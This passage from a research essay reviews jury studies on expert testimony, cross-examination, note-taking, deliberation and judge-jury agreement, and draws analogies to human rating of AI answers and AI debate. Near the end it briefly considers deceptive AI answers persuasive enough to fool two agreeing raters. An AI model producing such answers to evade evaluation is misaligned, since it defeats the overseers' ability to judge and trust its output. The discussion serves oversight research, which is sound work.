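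Jurors did somewhat better in a 2009 study by Levett and Kovera that used a sexual harassment case. When the opposing expert addressed the methods, people rated a study with a control group as more valid than one without, and rated the expert who presented it as more competent. But their verdicts did not follow these ratings. Levett tested several improvements to the procedure in a simulated murder trial for a 2005 doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, and judged them promising but in need of more research.

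According to Kovera's article, the exception is a 2015 experiment in which she and Jones had the opposing expert use a visual demonstration. It showed jurors the flaws in the study and how each one undermined the first expert's conclusion. Jurors then became sensitive to the quality of the evidence. Explaining why each flaw mattered may have helped most, because in the earlier experiments people often remembered a flawed detail without seeing why it was important.

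### Contrary readings of a fingerprint

The largest effects of an opposing expert come from forensic science. *Battling to a draw* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2021) gave 1,716 adults a robbery case. A control group heard no fingerprint evidence. The rest heard the prosecution's examiner match a fingerprint to the defendant, and some of them also heard one of three defense experts. The first explained that fingerprint comparison is subjective and carries a general risk of error. The second had examined the print and thought it too poor to compare. The third had examined it and concluded that the print was not the defendant's. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by the research center that funded the study, gives the share of people who voted to convict.

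| Testimony | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
| Prosecution's expert alone | 76% |
| Defense expert on method and error | 58% |
| Defense expert who found the print unusable | 38% |
| Defense expert who excluded the defendant | 32% |

The fingerprint evidence raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. The expert who questioned the method removed about a third of that increase, the one who found the print unusable removed nearly three quarters, and the one who excluded the defendant as its source removed about 85%. Jurors responded much more to a different conclusion about the print than to a reason to doubt the technique.

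Their preference is a little odd, because the expert who excluded the defendant, like the prosecution's examiner, had compared the prints by eye. Jurors who took the warning about subjective comparison seriously should have applied it to the exclusion too. But a juror given only a general warning has to work out how much it matters in this case, whereas a contrary reading directly disputes the match. A person rating an AI's answer would probably react the same way, giving less weight to the fact that such systems often make mistakes than to another system's different answer.

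The effect also depended on jurors' values. CSAFE reports people's average estimates of how likely it was that the defendant had committed the robbery. Without fingerprint evidence, the average was 47% among people who thought false acquittals were the worse error and 49% among people who thought false convictions were worse. Among people who heard the same testimony that the print was unusable, the averages were 69% and 55%, respectively. People who fear different errors may reasonably demand different amounts of proof, but that should affect their verdicts more than their view of the facts.

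Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich ran a similar test with firearms evidence instead of fingerprints in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination*. Most participants would have convicted on the examiner's testimony alone, and guilty verdicts fell significantly when the defense called an expert. Participants also thought less of the examination in the case and of firearms examination in general. Hans reports that a defense expert who only described research on the technique's limits was successful in this study. An expert can therefore succeed by criticizing the method without offering a different interpretation of the evidence, though the criticism may need to cite specific studies.

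Both experiments show that a defense expert can cancel the effect of a forensic match on jurors. This matters a great deal to innocent defendants, because people tend to believe that fingerprint experts cannot be wrong. But the prosecution's evidence stayed the same throughout, so the experiments do not show that jurors would have resisted the defense expert if the match had been correct.

### Thirty-two juries and two rat studies

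Most of this research tested people who decided alone. Salerno and colleagues tested groups, and directly compared a good study with a bad one. They recruited 192 students who scored in the top or bottom third of a large pool on need for cognition, and put three from each third on each of 32 juries. The juries listened to a recorded trial adapted from the PCB case that Cooper and colleagues used in 1996. The plaintiff's expert had a study showing that PCBs caused cancer in rats, and the defense's expert had a study that found no link.

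The strong study had a control group, gave the rats realistic doses, and had passed peer review, while the other study had none of these merits. Half the juries heard the strong study from the plaintiff's expert and half from the defense's. The two experts had similar credentials and fees and testified about equally often, so jurors could not use surface cues to identify the better science. Salerno and colleagues called a verdict accurate if it agreed with the strong study.

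Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weak study. Jurors gave a private verdict and rated both experts, deliberated for up to half an hour, then answered the same questions again. The table shows the average credibility ratings on a six-point scale.

| What the weak expert's cross-examination covered | When | Strong expert | Weak expert | Gap |
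|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person only | Before deliberation | 4.64 | 4.88 | −0.24 |
| The person only | After deliberation | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |
| The person and the research | Before deliberation | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| The person and the research | After deliberation | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |

Jurors who had just heard a lawyer explain the flaws in the weak expert's testimony still rated the strong and weak experts almost equally. Their ratings diverged only after they deliberated. The strong expert gained credibility and the weak one lost it, so the jurors had not simply become more skeptical of both. Salerno and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments may have found cross-examination ineffective because their jurors never deliberated.

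The statistical analysis of the verdicts gave the same result. Deliberation made individual jurors more accurate when the lawyer had attacked the research. When the lawyer had attacked only the expert personally, jurors low in need for cognition shifted toward the weak study, though this shift fell just short of statistical significance. The other jurors did not change reliably.

The plain averages are less convincing. On a 22-point scale that combines each juror's verdict with their confidence in it, accuracy rose by 1.2 points during deliberation whether or not the lawyer had attacked the research. A difference appears only in a model that accounts for jurors' need for cognition. The credibility ratings are better evidence that attacking the research helped.

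Only 13 of the 32 juries reached the accurate verdict. About a fifth ran out of time, so roughly a dozen must have agreed on the verdict that the weak study supported. This is hard to reconcile with the jurors' private ratings after deliberation, which averaged about 17 out of 22, well on the accurate side. Salerno and colleagues do not report how the 13 juries divided between the two kinds of cross-examination. A court would be dissatisfied with either kind if the best trials produced results like these, though real jurors have more than half an hour to deliberate.

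### Why remarks about credentials helped

Salerno and colleagues also transcribed the deliberations and sorted all 1,642 comments about the experts. Of these, 80% were about substance, such as the missing control group or the size of the doses, and 14% were about surface cues, mostly credentials and how often the expert had testified. This fits the Arizona recordings, where jurors rarely asked experts about their qualifications.

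Juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to surface cues were more likely to reach the accurate verdict, which is surprising because those cues, by design, carried no information about which study was better. The result is also fragile, with a p-value of 0.048 and a published 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

A closer analysis found that surface remarks went with accurate verdicts only when they came from jurors who already favored the strong study, and only in juries that had heard the flaws in the weak one. Fellow jurors rated these people as more persuasive, but rated jurors on the wrong side as less persuasive when they made such remarks. Salerno and colleagues explain this by the variety of people on a jury. A juror who understands the problem with the control group has to convince others who don't, and some of them respond better to "he always testifies for the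 companies" than to another explanation of the control group.

On this account, cross-examination gave some jurors the right answer, and surface cues helped them spread it. The cues did no harm because they favored neither expert. If the expert with the weak study had been more eminent, jurors on the wrong side would have had the better surface arguments. Lawyers who choose witnesses for their credentials try to create that situation.

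The pattern may also have nothing to do with persuasion. Jurors chose whether to remark on credentials, so juries that did so often may have differed in other ways. In a later check, juries that made more comments overall were less likely to be accurate. Perhaps some juries saw the answer quickly and had time for side issues, while others argued about the studies at length because they were stuck.

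### Disagreement as evidence

Cross-examination or an opposing expert improves lay judges' decisions when the critic names a specific flaw they can understand and shows why it undermines the conclusion, and when the judges then discuss it. The evidence for each condition comes from one or two experiments, mostly with students, and the improvement appears more reliably in ratings than in verdicts. When the critic attacks the person or merely disagrees, lay judges tend to discount everyone.

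Jurors are sometimes right to discount all the experts. Suppose that 90% of fingerprint matches offered in court are correct, and that an independent examiner would dispute 5% of correct matches and 50% of wrong ones. If the defense asks only one examiner, who disputes the match, the chance that the match is correct falls from 90% to about 47%, so jurors who think either side is equally likely to be right are about right.

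But the defense may ask ten examiners and call whichever one disagrees. At least one of the ten will dispute a correct match about 40% of the time and a wrong match almost always. When one does, the match is still about 78% likely to be correct, so jurors who treat the two experts as cancelling out will disregard good evidence. Jurors see one expert on each side either way, and they rarely learn how many others the lawyer consulted.

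Discounting a sound expert is as much an error as believing a flawed one, and it is harder to notice because a jury that ends up undecided seems to have been careful. The problem is more extreme in a debate between AIs, because the second debater is assigned to disagree whether or not the first is right. The judge can therefore learn only from the content of the objection, and moving toward even odds merely because the second debater disagrees is a mistake.

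## Which changes to jury procedure have measured effects

Besides using cross-examination and opposing experts, courts have tried letting jurors take notes, question witnesses or discuss the case before it ends. Many of these reforms began in Arizona, where the trial judge B. Michael Dann argued in 1993 that a trial should work more like a classroom. Jurors tend to like the reforms. *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004) cites a Massachusetts pilot program in which 96% of jurors found note-taking at least somewhat helpful and a Tennessee one in which 90% found notebooks useful.

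People can like an aid without learning anything from it, though. Few experiments include both questions with known answers, which are needed to measure understanding, and a case in which the evidence clearly favors one side, which is needed to measure the quality of verdicts.

### Notes and questions

Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod randomly decided in 67 real Wisconsin trials whether jurors could take notes and whether they could submit written questions for witnesses (*Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials*, 1988). They then ran a similar experiment in 160 trials across the country (*Trial Complexity*, 1994). Jurors, judges and lawyers filled out questionnaires afterwards.

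Most jurors took notes when they could. *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (Heuer and Penrod, 1996) sums up both experiments and reports no evidence that notes improved recall. It also reports that notes did not distract jurors, favor one side or give note-takers undue influence, as opponents had predicted they would. Notes were also accurate in a later mock-jury study, where jurors referred aloud to them 142 times while deliberating and the only error was a witness's last name.

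Note-taking has looked more helpful in mock trials. In *Notetaking Can Aid Juror Recall* (Rosenhan, Eisner and Robinson, 1994), 128 college students watched the same trial, and those who took notes remembered somewhat more. In a later experiment by ForsterLee and Horowitz, juries that took notes on a complex injury case recognized more of the facts and rejected more statements that nobody had made at trial.

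Field experiments and mock-jury studies measured memory differently. Each jury in the field experiments heard a different case, so Heuer and Penrod relied on jurors' own reports, which could easily miss a modest improvement. It is too early for firm conclusions, but taking notes probably helps people remember a little more. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing the notes, because mock jurors who could also consult them when answering questions did not do significantly better than those who could not. People rating AI outputs can usually reread the text, so they may gain more from summarizing an answer in their own words than from another copy of it.

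Jurors who are allowed to ask questions ask few. In the national experiment, they submitted at least one question in 51 of the 71 trials where the judge told them they could. The averages in the two experiments were 2.3 to 5.1 questions per trial, or less than one an hour, according to The Jury Expert, a publication on trial practice. Jurors who could ask questions felt better informed, especially when the evidence or the law was complex, but their questions did not reveal important new issues.

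Defense lawyers have worried that jurors' questions will help prosecutors fill gaps in their case. After a pilot program in 239 Colorado criminal trials, 90% of prosecutors but only 30% of defense lawyers favored letting jurors ask questions. Heuer and Penrod found no prejudicial effect in the trials they studied.

### Notebooks and checklists

Dann and colleagues then tested whether such aids improve understanding as well as confidence. They recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, and formed 60 juries of eight. Each jury watched a 70-minute video of a robbery trial and then deliberated.

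The police had found two hairs in a sweatshirt that the robber had apparently thrown away. Their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and unlike the DNA in a cell's nucleus, it cannot identify one person. The prosecution's expert estimated that six men in the area would match, apart from the defendant's maternal relatives. The defense expert estimated 57, because some people carry slightly different versions of the sequence in different cells (heteroplasmy), so a small mismatch cannot rule a man out.

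Ten juries had no aids, and ten could only take notes. Another 30 could take notes and had one further aid: written questions, a notebook or a checklist. The last ten had all of these aids. The notebook contained the experts' slides, a glossary and a list of witnesses. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) reproduces the checklist. Its first question is whether the sweatshirt was probably the robber's, and its last is how likely it is that the hairs were the defendant's.

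Jurors answered eight factual questions about the DNA evidence before and after deliberating. None of the five combinations of aids produced significantly better scores than having no aids. Across all combinations, the 20 juries with notebooks scored higher after deliberation than the 40 without them (p = 0.04). Based on the published statistics, the gain appears to be between a third and half of one question. Juries with checklists also did better, but the difference was clear only on a longer test with two added questions about probability (p = 0.027).

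This is weak evidence. Testing four aids on two versions of a test gives eight chances to find a difference. If no aid worked, the chance of at least one result reaching p < 0.05 could be as high as one in three. Juries with notebooks scored higher than juries that could only take notes, but not significantly higher than juries with no aids, so the notes-only juries may just have done badly. The experiment could also have missed real benefits, because with ten juries in each group, two groups probably had to differ by at least 0.7 questions for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

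Only two of the 20 juries with a checklist tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway. The National Institute of Justice reports that jurors who used the checklist or notebook outscored jurors who had them but ignored them. However, only about a dozen jurors ignored their notebooks, and those who used the materials were probably more attentive in other ways.

Letting jurors ask questions, which DNA specialists on call answered, did not raise scores. Only 22% of jurors who could ask a question did so, and they had taken about 13 math and science courses on average, compared with about 9 for the rest. Some of the others said they did not understand the material well enough to ask. The people who most need to ask questions may therefore benefit least from being allowed to, and this could also apply to people who question an AI system about its answer. Hans notes that the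 trial lasted only an hour and had only two experts, so notes and questions may help more in a long trial.

### What deliberation adds

Deliberation raised the average score from 5.6 to 5.8 out of 8, a statistically significant but small gain of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Education affected scores much more. Jurors with less education may have gained the most partly because others had little room to improve, since 62 people had answered every question correctly before deliberating.

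All 60 juries deliberated, so the experiment had no control group for measuring the effect of discussion. Some of the gain might have come from answering the same questions twice or having more time to think, in which case discussion had an even smaller effect.

Deliberation also helped jurors with facts more than with reasoning. The gain disappeared when the researchers added the two questions about probability. Only about half the jurors rejected the defense lawyer's claim that the match was completely irrelevant because other men could have left the hairs, and deliberation did not increase that share.

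Many jurors may also have made the opposite mistake, called the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that a random innocent man would match with the chance that a man who matches is innocent. If 57 local men could have left the hairs and nothing else pointed to the defendant, the chance that the hairs were his would be 1 in 57, even though the test excluded 99.8% of men. In the study, 48% of jurors agreed that the DNA evidence left about a 1% chance that someone else had committed the crime. Some of them may have been right. As Dann and colleagues point out, a juror who thought guilt and innocence equally likely on the other evidence, and who put the chance of a random match at 1%, could correctly arrive at about 1%.

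Recordings of the deliberations show jurors correcting some errors and spreading others. The researchers gave the defendant a half-brother with a different mother to mislead jurors who forgot how mitochondrial DNA is inherited. According to Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007), in *Science in the Jury Box*, nearly every jury mentioned the half-brother, and jurors who explained why he could not have left the hairs readily persuaded the others. But some jurors also repeated the prosecutor's argument that heteroplasmy did not matter because the defendant showed no sign of it. That argument was wrong because near matches among other men still counted.

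Juries in which at least one juror explicitly combined the DNA match with other evidence, such as the defendant's scar, also convicted more often. Of these 36 juries, 44% convicted and 28% acquitted, compared with 17% and 67% of the other juries. The researchers could not tell whether the remarks caused the difference, because jurors who already favored conviction had more reason to make them, and deliberations that included them lasted longer. The researchers had made the rest of the evidence ambiguous, so neither verdict was clearly right.

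Deliberation had a larger effect in Salerno and colleagues' experiment with two rat studies, especially when a lawyer had already explained the flaws in the weak study. Together, the two experiments suggest that deliberation works best when someone in the group already has the right point to make, so the makeup of the group matters. Hans cites two mock-jury studies by Bergold and Kovera in which members of diverse juries made high-quality contributions more often. She also favors twelve-person juries and unanimous verdicts.

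### Discussion before the trial ends

Arizona's most disputed reform lets civil jurors discuss the evidence during breaks, as long as they are all present in the jury room and reserve judgment about the outcome. *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, by Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, explains the argument for it. A juror who misunderstands a witness on the first day may misinterpret everything that follows, but in a discussion another juror could correct the mistake right away. Opponents feared that jurors would commit to the plaintiff, who presents evidence first.

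Two randomized experiments in real trials tested the rule that lets jurors discuss the case before deliberations. Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman used questionnaires in civil trials in four Arizona counties in 1997 and 1998, and found that judges agreed with the verdicts about as often with early discussion as without it. Diamond and colleagues filmed the 50 Tucson trials that also supplied the evidence on jurors' questions. The recordings show jurors using breaks to review testimony and clear up confusion, and sometimes saying who should win despite the instruction to wait.

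Neither experiment showed that early discussion systematically favored one side, but 50 trials are too few to rule out a large effect. If 25 trials had allowed early discussion and plaintiffs had won half of the other 25, early discussion would have had to change the plaintiffs' win rate by about 35 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

*Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*, from Palo Alto University, describes a 2018 study of mock juries by Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung. Some juries discussed the case after the plaintiff's evidence and before the defense's. Overall, this changed the rate of verdicts for the plaintiff by 26.5 percentage points, in favor of whichever side's stronger evidence came after the discussion. Kerr and Jung suggest that jurors treated the earlier evidence as "already covered" and concentrated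 on the later evidence when they deliberated.

These results are compatible with the Arizona ones. Strong evidence comes early in some trials and late in others, so a bias toward late evidence could change many verdicts and still average out across a county. Kerr and Jung acknowledge that their juries had only one brief discussion, in an evenly matched case, and that frequent discussions or a lopsided case might produce a different effect. They still think courts should keep the traditional ban on discussion during trial until researchers know more. The same bias could also affect a group of raters who discussed one AI's answer before reading the other's.

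### Instructions and tutorials

Dann also proposed that judges explain the law at the start of a trial instead of the end, so that jurors know what to listen for. In a 1993 experiment by ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois, mock jurors in a complex injury case distinguished better between plaintiffs with stronger and weaker claims when they received the instructions at the start. This is a gain in sensitivity, but one mock trial is weak evidence.

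The content of instructions has been tested better. In 2012 New Jersey began giving jurors detailed warnings about the weaknesses of eyewitness memory. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute murder trial with either a strong or a weak eyewitness identification, followed by either the new instruction or a standard one. They found that the odds of a conviction were about 2.5 times as high with the standard instruction. But the new instruction reduced trust in strong and weak identifications equally.

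A 2013 tutorial by Pawlenko, Safer, Wise and Holfeld did better than the instruction. It taught people to evaluate an eyewitness by examining how the police interviewed the witness, how they conducted the lineup and what the witness could have seen. Mock jurors who had this training convicted more often when the eyewitness evidence was strong than when it was weak, while those who saw other presentations did not. This may be because the tutorial gave jurors a procedure for applying reasons for doubt to a case, while the instruction mostly gave them the reasons, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

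Similar training might help people judge scientific studies. Hans reports that a few studies have found that training helps people understand statistics and causation, and that a tutorial video for patent juries greatly increased jurors' knowledge in a small test. Some patent lawyers objected that the video, produced by the Federal Judicial Center, favored the Patent Office's view and might bias jurors. Anyone who trains raters for an AI developer could bias them in the same way, by choosing which flaws they look for. Only telling raters that AI systems make mistakes would probably work like New Jersey's instruction and lower ratings of good and bad answers alike.

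Courts can also guide jurors through the questions on the verdict form. In the national field experiment, special verdict forms, which ask about specific issues instead of only who wins, seemed to help jurors more than judges' comments or summaries of the evidence did. However, Heuer and Penrod randomly assigned only whether jurors could take notes and ask questions, so judges who used special forms may also have managed their trials better in other ways.

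### Experts whom neither side controls

None of these aids changes the experts the parties present, but courts can also appoint their own. Rubinfeld and Cecil (2018), in *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court*, describe three roles for a court-appointed expert. The expert may testify in open court and face cross-examination, advise the judge on scientific questions much as a law clerk advises on legal ones, or serve as a special master, who takes responsibility for resolving part of the case and writes a report.

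Appointing a neutral expert is the only one of these changes that gives the jury another witness, and some lawyers fear that jurors would simply obey an expert chosen by the court. In 1991 Brekke and colleagues tested this with a simulated rape trial and found that a court-appointed expert had no more influence on mock jurors than one called by a party. The experiment did not test whether a neutral expert helps jurors tell sound science from unsound science, which is the main reason to appoint one.

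Judges rarely use their power to appoint experts. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center and reported in 1993 that only about one in five had ever appointed one, and about half of those had done so just once. Judges saw the step as exceptional and were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the case. They also had trouble finding suitable experts and arranging payment. Some scientists are willing to advise, however. In Diamond and Lempert's survey of members of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 54% had been asked for advice in a legal matter, and most of those had agreed at least once.

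When judges appointed experts, the result almost always followed the expert's advice. Cecil and Willging found only two exceptions among 58 responses. This is a reason to worry more about obedience than the mock-jury result alone would suggest. But the same pattern would also appear if the experts were right, or if the parties settled once they knew the expert's opinion.

In the best-known example of a court appointing neutral experts, Sam Pointer, the judge coordinating federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants, chose four scientists from different fields in 1996 to review the evidence. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused connective-tissue disease, a question on which the parties had been presenting rival experts for years. But neutral experts can also make mistakes, and jurors won't catch them if they stop listening to experts who disagree.

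A blinded expert gives an opinion without knowing which side requested it. An intermediary chooses the expert and passes on the case file, and the party that requested the opinion may then call the expert as its own witness. In the mock malpractice trial that Robertson and Yokum published in 2012, using a blinded expert doubled a party's odds of winning.

A lawyer may be able to consult several blinded experts and call only a favorable one, as with ordinary experts. Jurors should therefore give a blinded expert extra trust only if they also learn how many others the party consulted. The experiment shows that jurors value independence, but not that blinding makes their verdicts more accurate, because it did not compare a party that deserved to win with one that did not.

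Opposing experts can also testify together, answering the same questions side by side, and may question each other. Australian courts developed this procedure, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". Judges in Australia and England who have used it generally speak well of it, but they decide most of those cases without a jury, and researchers have barely tested whether it helps jurors. Hans mentions a simpler version for American trials, in which opposing experts testify back to back instead of days or weeks apart. Diamond proposed this to make it easier for jurors to compare the experts, which is plausible but has not been measured.

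### The safeguards compared

In this table, an effect on verdicts means a change in what jurors decided. The only experiments here that could show whether verdicts followed the strength of the evidence more closely are those in the rows on early instructions, eyewitness warnings and tutorials, and the rat-study experiment in the row on deliberation.

| Safeguard | Best test | Effect on comprehension | Effect on verdicts | Strength of evidence | Nearest equivalent in AI rating |
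|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking | Heuer and Penrod: 227 real trials; several mock trials | Better recall in mock trials, none found in real ones | None found | Good on lack of harm, mixed on benefit | Raters summarize each answer in writing |
| Juror questions | The same real trials; DNA mock juries | Jurors felt better informed, but test scores did not rise | No sign of bias | Moderate | Raters question the system |
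| Notebooks | Dann and colleagues: 60 mock juries | Small gain, but not over juries with no aids | No right verdict to compare with | Weak | Source documents and a glossary |
| Checklists | The same mock juries | Small gain, mainly with probability questions included | No right verdict to compare with | Weak | A step-by-step rating guide |
| Deliberation | The same mock juries; Salerno and colleagues | Small gain on facts, none once probability questions counted | More accurate in some conditions | Moderate | Raters discuss, then rate again |
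| Discussion before the end | Two Arizona field experiments; Kerr and Jung's mock juries | Size of any gain unclear | No overall bias in real trials; large shift toward later evidence in mock ones | Moderate | Raters discuss one answer before reading the other |
| Early instructions | One 1993 mock-jury experiment | Clearer distinctions between plaintiffs | Decisions fit the strength of claims better | Weak | Raters see the criteria before the answers |
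| Warnings about eyewitnesses | One 2015 experiment, 335 mock jurors | No better at telling strong from weak | Fewer convictions in both | Moderate | A warning that AI systems make mistakes |
| Tutorials on method | One 2013 experiment on eyewitnesses | Better use of the evidence | More convictions on strong evidence than on weak | Promising but thin | Training to check for specific flaws |
| Special verdict forms | Heuer and Penrod: comparison without random assignment | Jurors seemed to benefit | No good test | Weak | Separate ratings for separate questions |
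| Court-appointed experts | Brekke and colleagues' mock jurors | No good test | No more influence than a party's expert | Weak | An independent adviser whom the developer chooses |
| Blinded experts | Robertson and Yokum: 275 mock jurors | No good test | Odds of winning roughly doubled | Moderate on influence, none on accuracy | A reviewer who does not know which answer to support |
| Experts testifying together | Judges' opinions | No good test | No good test | Very weak | Two systems answer each other's points directly |

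## Whether verdicts match those of better-informed judges

Researchers can write a mock case so that one verdict is clearly better, but in most real trials nobody knows the right verdict. To check real juries, researchers ask someone else to decide the same case. Most have asked the trial judge, who knows the law and has seen many trials. A few have compared malpractice verdicts with the opinions of physicians, who know the subject the experts argued about.

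### Asking the judge in the same trial

Comparing jury trials with judge-only trials can mislead, because the parties help choose who decides and may send different cases to juries and judges. Kalven and Zeisel avoided this problem in *The American Jury* (1966). They had 555 judges report on 3,576 criminal jury trials held in 1954, 1955 and 1958, giving both the jury's verdict and the verdict they would have reached without a jury.

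Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with 318 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Like Kalven and Zeisel, they counted half of the deadlocked juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

| Outcome | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both for conviction | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both for acquittal | 14% | 13% |
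| Only the judge for conviction | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury for conviction | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

In most disagreements, the jury acquitted someone whom the judge would have convicted. According to Farrell and Givelber, Kalven and Zeisel attributed 54% of the disagreements to different evaluations of the evidence and 40% to jurors' feelings about the defendant or the law. But both percentages are based on the judges' guesses about what had moved the jurors.

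Eisenberg and colleagues surveyed jurors as well as judges, and concluded that juries need stronger evidence to convict. In cases where judges rated the evidence at the midpoint of a seven-point scale, the judges would have convicted about 65% of the time and the juries convicted about half the time. A judge and a jury can therefore understand the evidence equally well and still disagree, because they have different thresholds for reasonable doubt.

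Excluding deadlocked juries, agreement was 89% in Phoenix and 88% in Los Angeles but only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Prosecutors and defense lawyers in each city decide which cases to settle with a plea bargain, so the cases that reached juries may have differed in difficulty.

In civil trials, Kalven and Zeisel also found 78% agreement, but here the disagreements did not consistently favor either side. They never published their civil data in full, partly because the codebook was lost, but later figures are similar or higher. *How Judges View Civil Juries* (Hannaford, Dann and Munsterman, 1998) reports 84% agreement in Arizona civil trials.

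The judge's verdict in these studies is hypothetical, and a judge may think less carefully about a decision that affects nobody. The judge may also know facts that the jury never heard. Diamond and Salerno note in *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* that Kalven and Zeisel asked judges to write down their own verdict before the jury returned, but did not ask whether they had done so. A judge who already knew the jury's verdict might have leaned toward it, which would inflate agreement.

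### Complex trials

Kalven and Zeisel believed that when juries disagreed with judges, the cause was rarely that the jury had misunderstood the evidence. According to *Jury Research in America*, they reasoned that disagreements caused by misunderstanding would favor neither side and would be more common in difficult cases. In criminal trials, disagreements strongly favored the defendant and were no more common in difficult cases. But civil disagreements went both ways, so their direction does not show that civil juries, which hear most of the disputes over chemicals, drugs and product design, understood the evidence.

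Heuer and Penrod tested whether complexity affected how often judge and jury agreed in the 160 trials where they had varied note-taking and questions. From the judges' ratings, they identified three kinds of complexity: complicated evidence, complicated law and a large quantity of information. None was significantly related to agreement. This is fairly weak evidence that complexity has no effect, though. If the trials had been split evenly into simpler and more complex ones, agreement would have had to differ by about 20 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

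The felony trials had similar results. Judges and juries agreed in 76% of the trials where the judge thought the evidence was simple and 81% of those where the judge thought it was moderately complex. They agreed in only 7 of the 13 trials where the judge thought the evidence was highly complex, but in 13 of the 16 where the jurors thought so. These last two results are weak evidence because they come from so few trials.

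Few trials in any of these samples were highly complex. Judges classified fewer than 5% of the felony trials that way, and jurors about 6%. Among civil jury trials in 75 large counties in 1992, car accidents and injuries on someone's property accounted for nearly half, according to Hannaford and colleagues. Malpractice, defective products, toxic substances and business contracts together accounted for about 20%.

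An average over so many ordinary trials is a poor measure of agreement in the difficult ones. If judge and jury agreed in 82% of ordinary trials but only 62% of those that depended on experts, and a fifth of all trials depended on experts, the overall rate would still be 78%.

### What agreement can prove

Two people who decided at random would also agree fairly often if both usually chose the same answer. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculates this for both sets of criminal trials, leaving out deadlocked juries. In the 1950s trials, judges would have convicted 83.5% of defendants, and juries convicted 67.9%. If each had handed out verdicts at those rates without looking at the case, they would have agreed on

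0.835 × 0.679 + 0.165 × 0.321 = 0.62,

or 62% of cases. The observed rate without deadlocked juries was 80%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this comparison, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which gives (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47. For the newer trials it is 0.38. Spencer cites a textbook that classes such values as only fair to poor agreement.

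This correction is somewhat harsh. If most defendants who go to trial are guilty, a judge and a jury who were always right would also convict most of the time, so some of the agreement it attributes to luck may come from both being right. But the correction shows that 78% agreement is less impressive in criminal trials than in civil ones. Plaintiffs win roughly half of civil jury trials, so random verdicts would agree only about 50% of the time.

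Agreement is also not the same as accuracy. Suppose that judge and jury are equally accurate and that their errors are independent. If each is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

r = a² + (1 − a)², which gives a = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

With r at 0.78, a is about 0.87. Each would be right 87% of the time, and both would be wrong in fewer than 2% of trials. (The equation has a second solution, 13%, because two people who are nearly always wrong also agree.)

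Judges and juries watch the same witnesses, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Trial judges, like jurors, are poor at spotting flaws in studies, so a flawed study can mislead both. Judge and jury disagree in 22% of trials, and one of them must be wrong in each. If they are equally accurate, each is wrong alone in 11% of trials. The total error rate for each is that 11% plus the share of trials where both are wrong.

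| Trials in which both are wrong | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 1.6% (independent errors) | 87% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 39% | 50% |

All five rows produce exactly 78% agreement. If a convincing expert fooled everyone in the courtroom in one trial out of five, judge and jury would each be right only 69% of the time, and the agreement rate would not show it. Agreement could also stay level as trials get more complex, either because juries cope well or because judges and juries increasingly believe the same confident witness.

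When AI developers give the same answer to two lay raters and treat agreement as a sign of quality, they will miss any wrong answer persuasive enough to fool both. Comparing raters is therefore a good way to catch careless ratings but a poor way to catch deceptive answers.

### Spencer's estimates

Spencer tried to get further by stating the assumptions explicitly. If j is the judge's accuracy, k is the jury's and g is the extra agreement that results when they tend to be right or wrong in the same trials, then

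r = jk + (1 − j)(1 − k) + g.

Setting j equal to k and g to zero gives the formula above. From agreement rates of 77% in the newer trials and 80% in the older ones, Spencer estimates that juries were right at most 87% and 89% of the time. These limits hold if judges are on average at least as accurate as juries and g is not negative. Both conditions are plausible for criminal trials, because judges have more experience with the law and a case that confuses the jury will often confuse the judge too.

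The estimate of jury accuracy in the newer trials would fall to 82% if judges were 10 points more accurate than juries, or to 76% if shared errors added about 14 points of agreement.

Juries also seem much less accurate in close cases than on average. Spencer cites Gastwirth and Sinclair's analysis of part of the 1950s data, in which judge and jury agreed in 91% of the trials where the judge called the evidence clear and 59% of those where the judge called it close. Under the simple formula, those rates imply accuracies of about 95% and 72%. Since the formula overestimates accuracy, juries may have been wrong in more than a quarter of the close cases.

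A more detailed model uses the ratings that judges and jurors gave the evidence in the newer trials. It treats the defendant's true status as a hidden variable and estimates how the verdicts and ratings depend on it. Spencer's *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals in Criminal Trials* (2007) reports that about 7% of the jury verdicts were wrongful convictions and 10% were wrongful acquittals, for a total error rate of about 17%. About 12% of the judges' verdicts were wrong, and nearly all of those errors were wrongful convictions.

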